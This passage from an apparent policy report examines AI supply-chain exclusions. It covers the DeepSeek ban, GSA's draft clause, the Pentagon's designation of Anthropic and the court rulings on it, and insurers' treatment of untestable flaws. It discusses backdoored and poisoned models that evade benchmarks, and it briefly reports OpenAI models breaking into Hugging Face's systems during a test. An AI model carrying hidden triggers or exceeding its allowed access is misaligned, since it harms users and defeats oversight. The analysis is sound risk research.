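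The contract clause gives companies little reason to search hard. A "reasonable inquiry" covers only information they already have, so a contractor that never asked which model its supplier used can honestly report that it found nothing. Agencies could require each supplier to sign a statement naming the base model and any model whose outputs it trained on, although a supplier further up the chain could still get it wrong or lie.

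Contractors had already faced a similar problem with Acronis. Roberts, Alvarado and Damalouji noted that neither the Act nor the rules explain what it means to use a banned product "in performance of a contract". It is unclear, for example, whether the ban applies to an engineer who asks DeepSeek a general programming question and then works on a government project. Cautious companies will probably ban DeepSeek altogether, while others may allow it because they expect nobody to check.

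Private companies and individuals without government contracts remain free to use DeepSeek.

### The proposed rule on "American AI Systems"

In March 2026, GSA proposed a much broader restriction in a draft clause for contracts that supply AI to the government. Contractors would be allowed to use only "American AI Systems", which GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines as systems "developed and produced in the United States". *AI for Government* (Eyre, Barbee-Garrett and colleagues, 2026) quotes a further ban on any AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities".

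Under its draft rule, GSA would not have needed to assess suppliers. The rule would have excluded French and British models as well as Chinese ones, even if no one had alleged wrongdoing by their developers. The Act, by contrast, requires the council to consider the evidence about a particular company, notify the company and read its reply.

It was also unclear which systems counted as American. Eyre and colleagues could not tell how GSA would decide where a system was "produced". Trade law sometimes asks where a product was last substantially transformed, which for software can mean where someone compiled the code. AI models have no obvious equivalent to compiling. If an American company fine-tunes a Chinese open-weight model in Virginia, it has arguably produced a new system, but almost all the weights may still be close to those the Chinese developer released. The ban on foreign components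 might apply to that system. Read strictly, it might also apply to an American model whose developer used a software library that a European university maintains.

Other parts of the draft dealt more directly with uncertainty about a model's behavior. GSA could have run automated tests on a system at any time, using its own benchmarks for bias, truthfulness and safety. Before replacing a model, a contractor would have had to offer the old and new versions side by side for 15 or 30 days, depending on the size of the change. It would also have had seven days to report any change that materially weakened safety guardrails relevant to lawful use. These terms would have applied to American suppliers, which the rule on origin did not restrict. They would have helped an agency notice when a hosted model changed, though ordinary benchmarks would probably miss a backdoor with a narrow trigger.

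Industry objected strongly to GSA's proposed AI clause. The CGP (2026), a contractors' trade group, opposed the ban on non-US components and asked GSA to exempt AI merely embedded in commercial tools or that helps staff without driving the work they deliver. On 19 March GSA dropped the clause from its next round of contract changes and gave companies until 3 April to comment, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

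In June GSA published a second draft of the clause, which Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes as substantially revised. The law firm PilieroMazza says the new version applies only where a large language model will process government data, but its requirements are more detailed and easier to enforce. GSA planned a public listening session for 14 July, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). The March version never took effect, and the clause was still a proposal on 20 July, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) described it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

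### Testing models on a government's own servers

In 2026, EU agencies instead tested Chinese open-weight models on their own secure infrastructure. When an agency hosts a model itself, the developer can't see the prompts or change the model unnoticed, and the agency can scan the weights.

This deals with most of Homeland Security's stated grounds against DeepSeek without excluding anyone. Any backdoor in the weights would remain, so an agency would still have to limit what the model could do. It might let the model summarise public documents but not write software for a tax system.

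Running a model this way also takes money and skilled staff, and a small agency may have neither. Its practical alternative to a ban may be an online service, which brings back the concerns about data.

Chinese authorities have similar worries about foreign models and have warned about services that relay them to users. A relay passes a user's prompts to a model elsewhere and sends back the answers, so its operator can read both. The operator could also substitute a cheaper or altered model, and most users would have no way to check. These risks remain even if the original developer is trustworthy.

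### The case for and against exclusion by origin

Excluding models by origin has the large advantage of needing no test. Current methods can't establish that a large language model is free of hidden flaws, so a government that waited for proof of a flaw would in practice keep using the model. A ban takes effect before any harm, and it does little damage if an equally good model is available from elsewhere. It also covers future versions, which matters because a foreign state could pressure a supplier years after the government had tested and approved the supplier's first model. The court in the Kaspersky case accepted much the same reasoning when it allowed Congress to act on a probability that was "not insignificant".

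An agency that drops a suspect model will have to use something in its place, so whether switching is worthwhile also depends on the replacement's risk. Suppose that a backdoor would cost the agency $1 billion and that switching models costs $1 million. If the suspect model has a 2% chance of containing a backdoor and its replacement has a 0.5% chance, switching lowers the expected loss by $15 million, far more than the cost of switching. If the replacement's chance is 1.95%, switching lowers the expected loss by only $500,000, which is half the cost of switching.

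Testing can reverse the comparison. If the suspect model passed a scan that catches 80% of backdoored models, its chance of containing a backdoor would fall to about 0.4%, as in the earlier calculation. That is slightly lower than the chance for the unscanned replacement. These probabilities are invented, and a skilled attacker could make the scan worthless, but the example shows that banning one supplier protects an agency only to the extent that the others deserve more trust.

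There are good reasons to think that some suppliers pose less risk than others. An American developer is not subject to Chinese intelligence law, and American courts can order the developer to hand over records. But outsiders can poison the public web text that developers in every country use, and an employee with a grievance could sabotage a model anywhere. The one earlier accusation that proved right concerned Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that a US agency had designed, so a rule covering only foreign suppliers would have missed it.

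A ban may also make officials less careful about the models they can still use. If agencies treat American origin as a sign that a model has no hidden flaws, a flaw in a widely used American model could do more damage than one in a Chinese model that few agencies had adopted.

Excluding AI by country of origin can also protect domestic companies from competition, whether or not officials intend it to. DeepSeek's models are mostly free, so removing them helps developers that charge for theirs. GSA's March draft had an explicit industrial aim, citing a White House memo that made buying American AI government policy. The draft's exclusion of models from allied countries is hard to explain by fear of sabotage alone. There are similar doubts about whether security concerns alone explain the Chinese authorities' treatment of Nvidia's H20 chip.

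Such a rule harms an honest supplier most by leaving it almost no way to get off the list. DeepSeek could move its servers, publish its training records and let inspectors repeat parts of its training, but it can't change Chinese law. A supplier that expects to be excluded whatever it does has less reason to take these steps, and buyers elsewhere lose evidence they could have used. The Act reduces this problem slightly by requiring officials to review each order every year and allowing them to cancel it. Officials could reduce it further by stating in each order what evidence would lead them to cancel it.

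The case for exclusion is strongest for online services, where the supplier holds the data and can change the model at any time. It is weaker for downloaded weights, and weakest for code or models that another company developed using a suspect model. The DeepSeek order treats all three alike and leaves any distinctions to the exceptions process. A better rule would ban the online service, allow isolated copies for limited work, and apply the same tests and monitoring to American models. A supplier's country of origin does not fully predict whether the US government will exclude it. In the same year, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, an American company, which challenged the decision in court.

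## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, as a supply chain risk. One senior official warned that Claude could contain backdoors, though he did not claim to have found one. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. A judge in California ruled in August that the government had no real grounds for its suspicion, but an appeals court in Washington ruled in September that it had sufficient grounds.

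### The contract dispute

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Lin found no concern about supply chain risk in the government's records from before late February 2026.

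Anthropic restricts Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow certain principles and refuse some requests. In the commercial version, it runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Customers agree to a usage policy, which is only a contract. Claude Gov, the version for national security work, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores.

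The policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might pick a target and launch a strike by itself. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that a private company should have no veto over lawful military operations.

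On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The ban and the two designations

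On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", a restriction that would have covered work unrelated to defence. The government later conceded that no law gave him the power to order this boycott.

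The formal designations followed the next week, under two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010 and covers national security systems. It lets the Secretary exclude a supplier because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert one. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the 2018 Act that Homeland Security later used against DeepSeek. It lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from the agency's contracts and subcontracts, and covers risks from "any person". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the prohibition to the department's contractors.

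*Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the military usually applies this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments. Anthropic had to file two lawsuits, both on 9 March, because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under section 4713.

### The government's argument

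Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the risk assessment. He argued that the Pentagon "would be forced to operate a black box controlled by a hostile party". The Pentagon can't tell from a model's weights what the model will do, and it depends on the developer for each new version. A company with strong moral objections to some lawful operations could train those objections into the next version without telling the Pentagon. Government lawyers later told Lin that Anthropic could do this "surreptitiously", whatever its contract said.

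The technical part of this argument is sound, since ordinary tests would probably miss a backdoor with a narrow trigger.

The government also had examples of Claude refusing work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian health agency, found that Claude rejected some of its prompts. A refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths, whether the cause was a hidden flaw or a published policy.

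Two other events added to the Pentagon's doubts. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also said that in a conversation with a software vendor, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Joel Thayer, a policy analyst who filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer says Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the resulting "operational uncertainty".

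Most of this would justify caution about any AI developer, since they all sell opaque systems and could all sabotage an update. The government needed a reason to think Anthropic was more likely than the others to do so, and its reason was the dispute itself.

An open quarrel is weak evidence of secret sabotage. A company that wanted to sabotage the Pentagon would have had a better opportunity by signing the contract and saying nothing. But Anthropic showed in the quarrel that it cared a great deal about how the military used Claude, which is a possible motive. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 supplier in 10,000 would sabotage a model, and that saboteurs are ten times as likely as honest suppliers to quarrel publicly over terms. The quarrel would then raise the chance of sabotage to about 1 in 1,000, which might still be too high for a weapons system. If saboteurs are no more likely than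 honest suppliers to quarrel, the dispute shouldn't change the estimate at all.

### From live access to future updates

The government's account of how Anthropic might do harm changed during the California case. In his memo of 2 March, Michael warned mainly that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic added new data. On 17 March he told the court it was "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

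Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector work responded in sworn statements that a deployed model is static, so it can't drift, and that Anthropic can't access it to change it or shut it down. They said Anthropic also can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and that any change requires training a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it. Anthropic is an interested party, but the government offered no evidence against these statements and relied on their description of testing in its own argument.

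Michael's next statement, on 24 March, dropped the warning about live interference and discussed only the risk in updates. By the summer, government lawyers were calling the threat "model poisoning". They wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern" (DoW is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon). They also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model.

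The new claim, about future updates, was much harder to refute. Engineers can check a military network's connections and permissions to see whether a company can reach a model on it, but no one can inspect an update that doesn't exist yet, and Anthropic couldn't prove how it would act in the future. The Pentagon had said it was auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious changes, but it did not tell Lin that the audit had found any.

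### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin ruled on 27 August that the President's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252 were unlawful. She called the government's record "slim". Michael's four-page memo contained the entire rationale. He dated it the Monday after Hegseth's Friday announcement, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Lin inferred that officials had written the justification to fit a decision already made.

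Her most serious finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Under the test she applied, Anthropic first had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without those statements.

Lin had direct evidence on the first point. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" when he announced the designation. Michael had written in his memo that the risk increased when the company began behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

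On the second point, the government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin didn't accept this. The Pentagon had worked under the same restrictions for two years without complaint. Its lawyers had also said that Anthropic could poison a model regardless of the contract, so accepting the term would not have removed the supposed danger.

She found that officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, though an unwilling supplier would presumably be more dangerous. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

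This conduct is strong evidence that officials did not see Anthropic as an enemy, but weaker evidence that they saw no risk at all. A government might accept a model for finding software flaws and still not want it in a weapons system, and officials might keep negotiating because a new contract could settle some of their concerns. The government gave Lin no evidence for any such explanation.

Lin also found that Anthropic didn't meet the definition in section 3252. She read the law as aimed at covert acts by hostile parties, and noted that the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". On that reading, a supplier doesn't become an adversary by insisting on contract terms in public. She wrote that even with the greatest deference, the Pentagon needed some "articulable basis", beyond distrust, for suspecting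 that Anthropic would commit sabotage.

The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth said no milder measure was available, but the record contained no discussion of one. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from the official negotiating the contract. The government gave Anthropic no chance to respond before acting, and Lin thought a reply could easily have corrected the mistake about live access.

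Lin's reasoning is weakest on testing. She noted that the Pentagon tests each model before using it, with prompts that resemble its intended uses, and that the government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a vulnerability Anthropic had introduced. Her conclusion was fair given the evidence she had, but such tests can't rule out a backdoor, and the government could have cited published research to show this. The government would still have had to explain why the danger was greater with Anthropic than with its competitors.

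Lin wrote that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked and end its contracts by ordinary lawful means, so it remained free to stop buying Claude. An agency therefore doesn't need to prove a flaw to change suppliers, but it needs a better justification to label a company a security risk and exclude it from other companies' contracts as well.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 8 April, the judges in the Washington case refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion under section 4713 while they considered it. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an online record of the case, quotes their reasoning. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war.

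On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk covered by the law. His opening summary gives three reasons:

1. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop it from doing certain tasks.
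2. On more than one occasion, these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
3. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

These reasons support the worry that the military might find Claude unavailable or unhelpful when it needed it. That is a simpler worry than a hidden flaw and a reasonable one for a buyer, and the government could document it much better than it could document a backdoor. None of the reasons is evidence of a hidden flaw, since Anthropic publishes the principles it trains Claude to follow and a user can see when the model refuses a task.

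The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its support for AI regulation, and that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object. In the majority's view, the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance "the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

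Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of "supply chain risk". Clearinghouse reports that she argued Anthropic fell within the Act's definition. That would have been a reason to agree with the majority, so the summary almost certainly omits the word "not".

### Why the two courts disagreed

| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law on supply chain risk | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
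| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Actions under review | The President's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the 3252 designation | The exclusion under 4713 |
| Reason for the government's action | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Inadequate, with no urgency to excuse it | Adequate |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

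The wording of the laws explains much of the disagreement about risk. Under section 3252, the government had to treat Anthropic as an adversary, which was hard to justify for a company it had vetted and praised. Section 4713 does not require this, and it also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to disrupt or manipulate its use. A developer that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks could arguably fit that description without being hostile.

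That reading is open to challenge. The list in section 4713 begins with sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction, so "otherwise manipulate" may cover only similar acts. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) says the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and argues that Congress's own statements point to different threats.

Lin was also judging much broader government actions. The President's ban applied to agencies with no role in national security, and Hegseth's boycott covered private business unrelated to the military. An exclusion that applies only to the Pentagon's own systems and the contractors who work on them is easier to defend.

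The standards of review matter less, because under both laws the courts had to decide whether the Pentagon had acted arbitrarily, and both owed it deference on national security. The 2018 Act also requires "substantial support" for an exclusion, and the majority found "ample support", which plainly meets that requirement. The standard was different for the free speech claim in California. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a likely motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted anyway.

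The judges also disagreed about what the same kinds of incident showed. Lin looked for signs of sabotage and found none. She noted that the CDC had been using the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov, that Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem, and that nothing suggested the CDC was dissatisfied. She also noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted, that Anthropic had no objection to the use of Claude in the military operation. The majority asked whether the Pentagon could rely on the product, and considered blocked tasks and the dispute over an operation good reasons for doubt.

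Both courts applied the same Constitution to largely the same events, so the different laws do not explain why they disagreed about motive. Hegseth may well have been angry about both the refusal and the criticism. In that case, the free speech claim depends on whether he would have excluded a company that refused in private. The majority found that the refusal was the reason for the exclusion, which is hard to reconcile with the government's statement that the danger existed whatever the contract said.

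The courts also disagreed about notice. Section 4713 normally requires an agency to hear from a supplier before excluding it, but lets the agency act immediately when there is an urgent national security need. Lin saw no urgency, since the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with deployed models, and the Pentagon controlled when it would install any new version. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". That court had held that the government must normally warn a company and let it respond before applying such a label. Anthropic was able to contest its exclusion afterwards but, judging by the court's docket, received the Pentagon's answer only in early June, three months after the exclusion took effect.

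### Effects on customers and contractors

Within hours of the President's post on 27 February, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. The Treasury and the State Department also cut ties with the company, and the agency that runs the nuclear weapons programme issued stop-work orders.

The figures for commercial damage come from Anthropic's own sworn statements. The company said more than 100 enterprise customers had contacted it with fears and doubts about being associated with it. It said one partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, had switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. It forecast that the full set of restrictions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue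 for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars".

The inquiries show that customers were worried, but Lin's order does not record how many left. The revenue forecast assumes that all the measures would stay in force, including the boycott that the government admitted it had no power to impose. The forecast loss was in the billions, while Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, which suggests that Anthropic expected most of the loss to come from other customers.

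The government answered that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring and its valuation had risen. Lin gave this little weight because she had blocked the President's ban, the boycott and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, before most of that growth. But the exclusion under section 4713 stayed in force throughout, so the growth is some evidence that Anthropic could do well without the Pentagon's business, as long as the wider measures were on hold.

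Accounts differ on whether the existing contracts were cancelled. Clearinghouse says the Pentagon cancelled them after the designation, but government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

Other companies had to work out what the ban covered. Trade associations told Lin of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Their members did not know what to do about products Claude had helped to make, the same problem contractors later faced with DeepSeek. The associations supported Anthropic in court, and the passage Lin quotes does not give the number of contracts terminated.

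The September ruling renewed the uncertainty. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. CCIA, a trade group that had backed Anthropic, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the court had widened the kinds of conduct that count as a supply chain risk. If CCIA is right, a software company that limits how the military may use its product now has reason to worry about exclusion, even if nobody suspects it of hiding anything.

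### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit decisions.

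The request was still pending on 20 November. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to take this case too. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, particularly since the court has already declined once to interfere with the military's choice of AI during a war.

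The government had also appealed Lin's order of 26 March, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Clearinghouse's record, updated in mid-November, lists no settlement. Unless the full court intervenes, section 4713 keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon, while Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's business with the civilian agencies it covers.

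## How insurers treat flaws they cannot test for

A company that is still allowed to use a suspect model may hope that insurance will cover its losses if the suspected flaw proves real. To price that risk, an insurer needs a record of past losses, clients whose losses are mostly independent, and a limit on how much it could lose in the worst possible year. A suspected hidden flaw makes all three hard to obtain.

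### Why a shared flaw costs so much to insure

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of a faulty model. The insurer can expect to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how much the yearly total varies, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million, or about $3.1 million. With $20 million available, the insurer could pay every claim in more than 99.8% of years.

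Now suppose all 1,000 clients use the same model, and the 1% is the chance that a single flaw in it causes a loss for every client. The expected total is still $10 million a year, but the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. The standard deviation rises to about $99.5 million. Insurers call such losses correlated because they share a cause and hit many clients at once.

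Correlation raises the premium because the insurer has to keep more money available. If investors want 5% a year for providing that money, $20 million costs $1 million a year, or $1,000 per client. Added to the expected loss of $10,000, that gives a premium of $11,000 before running costs. Keeping $1 billion available instead costs $50,000 per client and brings the premium to $60,000, six times the expected loss. Taking on more clients who use the same model doesn't lower the premium, because each one adds another $1 million to the worst case.

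Businesses don't all use the same model, but Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. If the 1,000 clients split evenly among three models, each with a separate 1% risk, the standard deviation of total losses falls to about $57 million, still 18 times what it would be if each client's losses were independent. The risks might not be fully separate, since poisoned text on the public web could reach all three models.

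Some hidden flaws would cause losses that are much less correlated. A backdoor triggered by one bank's name would harm only that bank, at least until someone discovered it and other users rushed to replace the model.

Insurers can learn little from past losses about how likely hidden flaws are to cause damage. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions and found no detailed published claims record for any policy that expressly covers AI. Even if such a record existed, a backdoor might not show up in it, because the damage could look like the result of an ordinary programming mistake.

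A year without claims is weak evidence against a flaw that would affect every client at once. If 1,000 clients face independent risks and none has a loss, the rule of three puts the yearly risk for each below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If one flaw would cause losses for all of them together, the year counts as a single trial, which rules out only yearly risks above 95% at the same confidence.

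The most one flaw could cost an insurer is limited in principle, since 1,000 policies of $1 million each can't cost more than $1 billion. But an insurer can't calculate that limit for a particular flaw if it never asked which models its clients use. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent coverage", meaning policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it.

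Clients also know more about their AI systems than the insurer does, and those with the most reason to worry have the most reason to buy cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as the most basic obstacle. It cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, in which generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of insurability. The report consistently lists two of the failed tests as the maximum possible loss and the insurer's lack of information, but gives the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another.

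### Exclusions for AI

Many insurers have responded by seeking permission to exclude AI. General liability insurance pays when a business injures someone, damages property or commits certain other wrongs, such as libel. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces their wording:

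- **CG 40 47** removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", the category that includes libel.
- **CG 40 48** removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from separate policies on a company's products and completed work.

Each exclusion applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which the forms define as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including code. This definition clearly covers coding assistants. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one cause of a loss. If a backdoored assistant weakened a boiler's control software and poor maintenance also contributed to an explosion, the insurer might refuse the whole claim.

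None of the three forms contains the word "alleged", although the same set of new forms excludes "actual or alleged" human trafficking. This difference gives a client some basis for arguing that an accusation about AI is not enough to remove cover. But the law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* points out that cover often depends on how the person suing describes the harm, so an accusation could still affect the outcome.

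Nobody yet knows how widely insurers will use these exclusions. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, and state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April 2026. A filing only gives an insurer the option to use the exclusions, and AIG, one of the largest insurers to file, said it had no current plans to do so. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that the number of insurers adopting the standard forms was unknown and that no leading court case had tested how to interpret them.

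The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for policies that cover claims against a company's directors, claims over professional mistakes, and claims over the management of employee benefits. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes its central phrase, "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. CSIS objects that a defendant could lose coverage just because a lawyer mentions AI in a complaint.

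Berkley's exclusion covers the actual or alleged use of AI, whether or not the AI has a flaw. The word "alleged" changes little for a company that openly uses a suspect model, because actual use is enough to trigger the exclusion. It matters more to a company that doesn't know whether it uses the model, such as one whose supplier renamed DeepSeek's weights and built them into a product.

This kind of exclusion can also apply when a flaw is only suspected. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a lawyer's talk to a forum at the Lloyd's insurance market in London, shows an "absolute exclusion" with the same central phrase. The exclusion also covers claims based on any demand or order that the company investigate or respond to the risks of AI. If shareholders sued directors for ignoring a regulator's order to check a model for backdoors, the insurer could refuse to pay even if the model turned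 out to have none.

Policyholders have some ways to resist AI exclusions. The law firm Haynes Boone says these exclusions may be negotiable, and quotes one limited to use "by the 'insured'", which might not apply to a supplier's use. Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, adds that courts read exclusions narrowly and against insurers. Haynes Boone and Crawford both represent policyholders, and courts have not yet applied this rule to most AI exclusions.

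Fenwick considers cyber insurance the most stable source of cover for AI risks so far, but Jeziorski reports in *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) that AI exclusions are spreading to cyber renewals too. Most cyber policies also cover an attack only if it involves an unauthorised human intruder or malicious code that a human deployed, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*. This older limitation became apparent after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

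A cyber insurer's duty to pay for a hidden flaw could depend on whether someone planted it, which often nobody can establish. If the flaw is a planted backdoor, a client could argue that the altered weights are malicious code. An accidental flaw would involve neither an attacker nor malicious code.

### Policies that expressly cover AI

There is now a small market for insurance against AI failures. CSIS reports that Armilla, which arranges cover backed by Lloyd's insurers, offers up to $25 million per client for problems such as underperformance and false output. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, offers up to $50 million. AIUC requires certification against its own safety standard, AIUC-1, with outside evaluations every quarter. Fortune describes AIUC's plan to combine insurance, audits and certification in one business.

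Munich Re's aiSure policy works much like a guarantee. The insurer and client agree on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and Munich Re pays if the model fails to meet it. AXA XL offers an add-on to its cyber policy that covers data poisoning, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. It does not cover a company that uses ChatGPT through OpenAI's service.

Leung and colleagues found eight products whose public descriptions claim to cover data poisoning. They examined marketing material, not signed contracts, so they treat their counts of covered threats as upper limits. Hardly any product addressed missing provenance, and none covered the combined losses when one model fails many clients.

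The tests these insurers require may reduce ordinary failures, but a model with a narrowly triggered backdoor could easily pass them, much as the SilentCall agents passed standard safety benchmarks. Insurers may also add exclusions to these newer policies. Trout and colleagues consider the risk of failures of an upstream model provider uninsurable, so they advise insurers to exclude the resulting losses for now. This would remove cover for losses from a backdoor that the developer planted. To enforce the exclusion, an insurer would have to trace the loss to the model, which Trout and colleagues say requires good logs and details of the training data.

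### A suspected backdoor that never activates

Most of these policies require a loss or a legal claim before the insurer pays, and a backdoor that never activates causes no direct harm. The table shows the likely result under each type of policy, based on public descriptions, but the result in a real case would depend on the signed contract.

| Policy | What it normally requires | If a backdoor is suspected but never activates |
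|---|---|---|
| General liability with CG 40 47 | Injury or damage with no link to generative AI | Nothing to pay, and nothing for the exclusion to remove |
| Directors' or professional liability with Berkley's exclusion | A claim not based on AI | A lawsuit over the suspicion would probably go unpaid |
| Cyber | An intrusion or malicious code | Probably no payment without evidence of either |
| aiSure | Performance below the agreed target | No payment, because the model performs normally |
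| Armilla | Losses from underperformance, false output or regulatory violations | Probably no payment |
| Testudo, a policy for companies that use generative AI | A lawsuit | No payment unless someone sues |
| AXA XL's addition | Poisoning, among other listed problems, in the client's own model | Unlikely to pay on suspicion alone |

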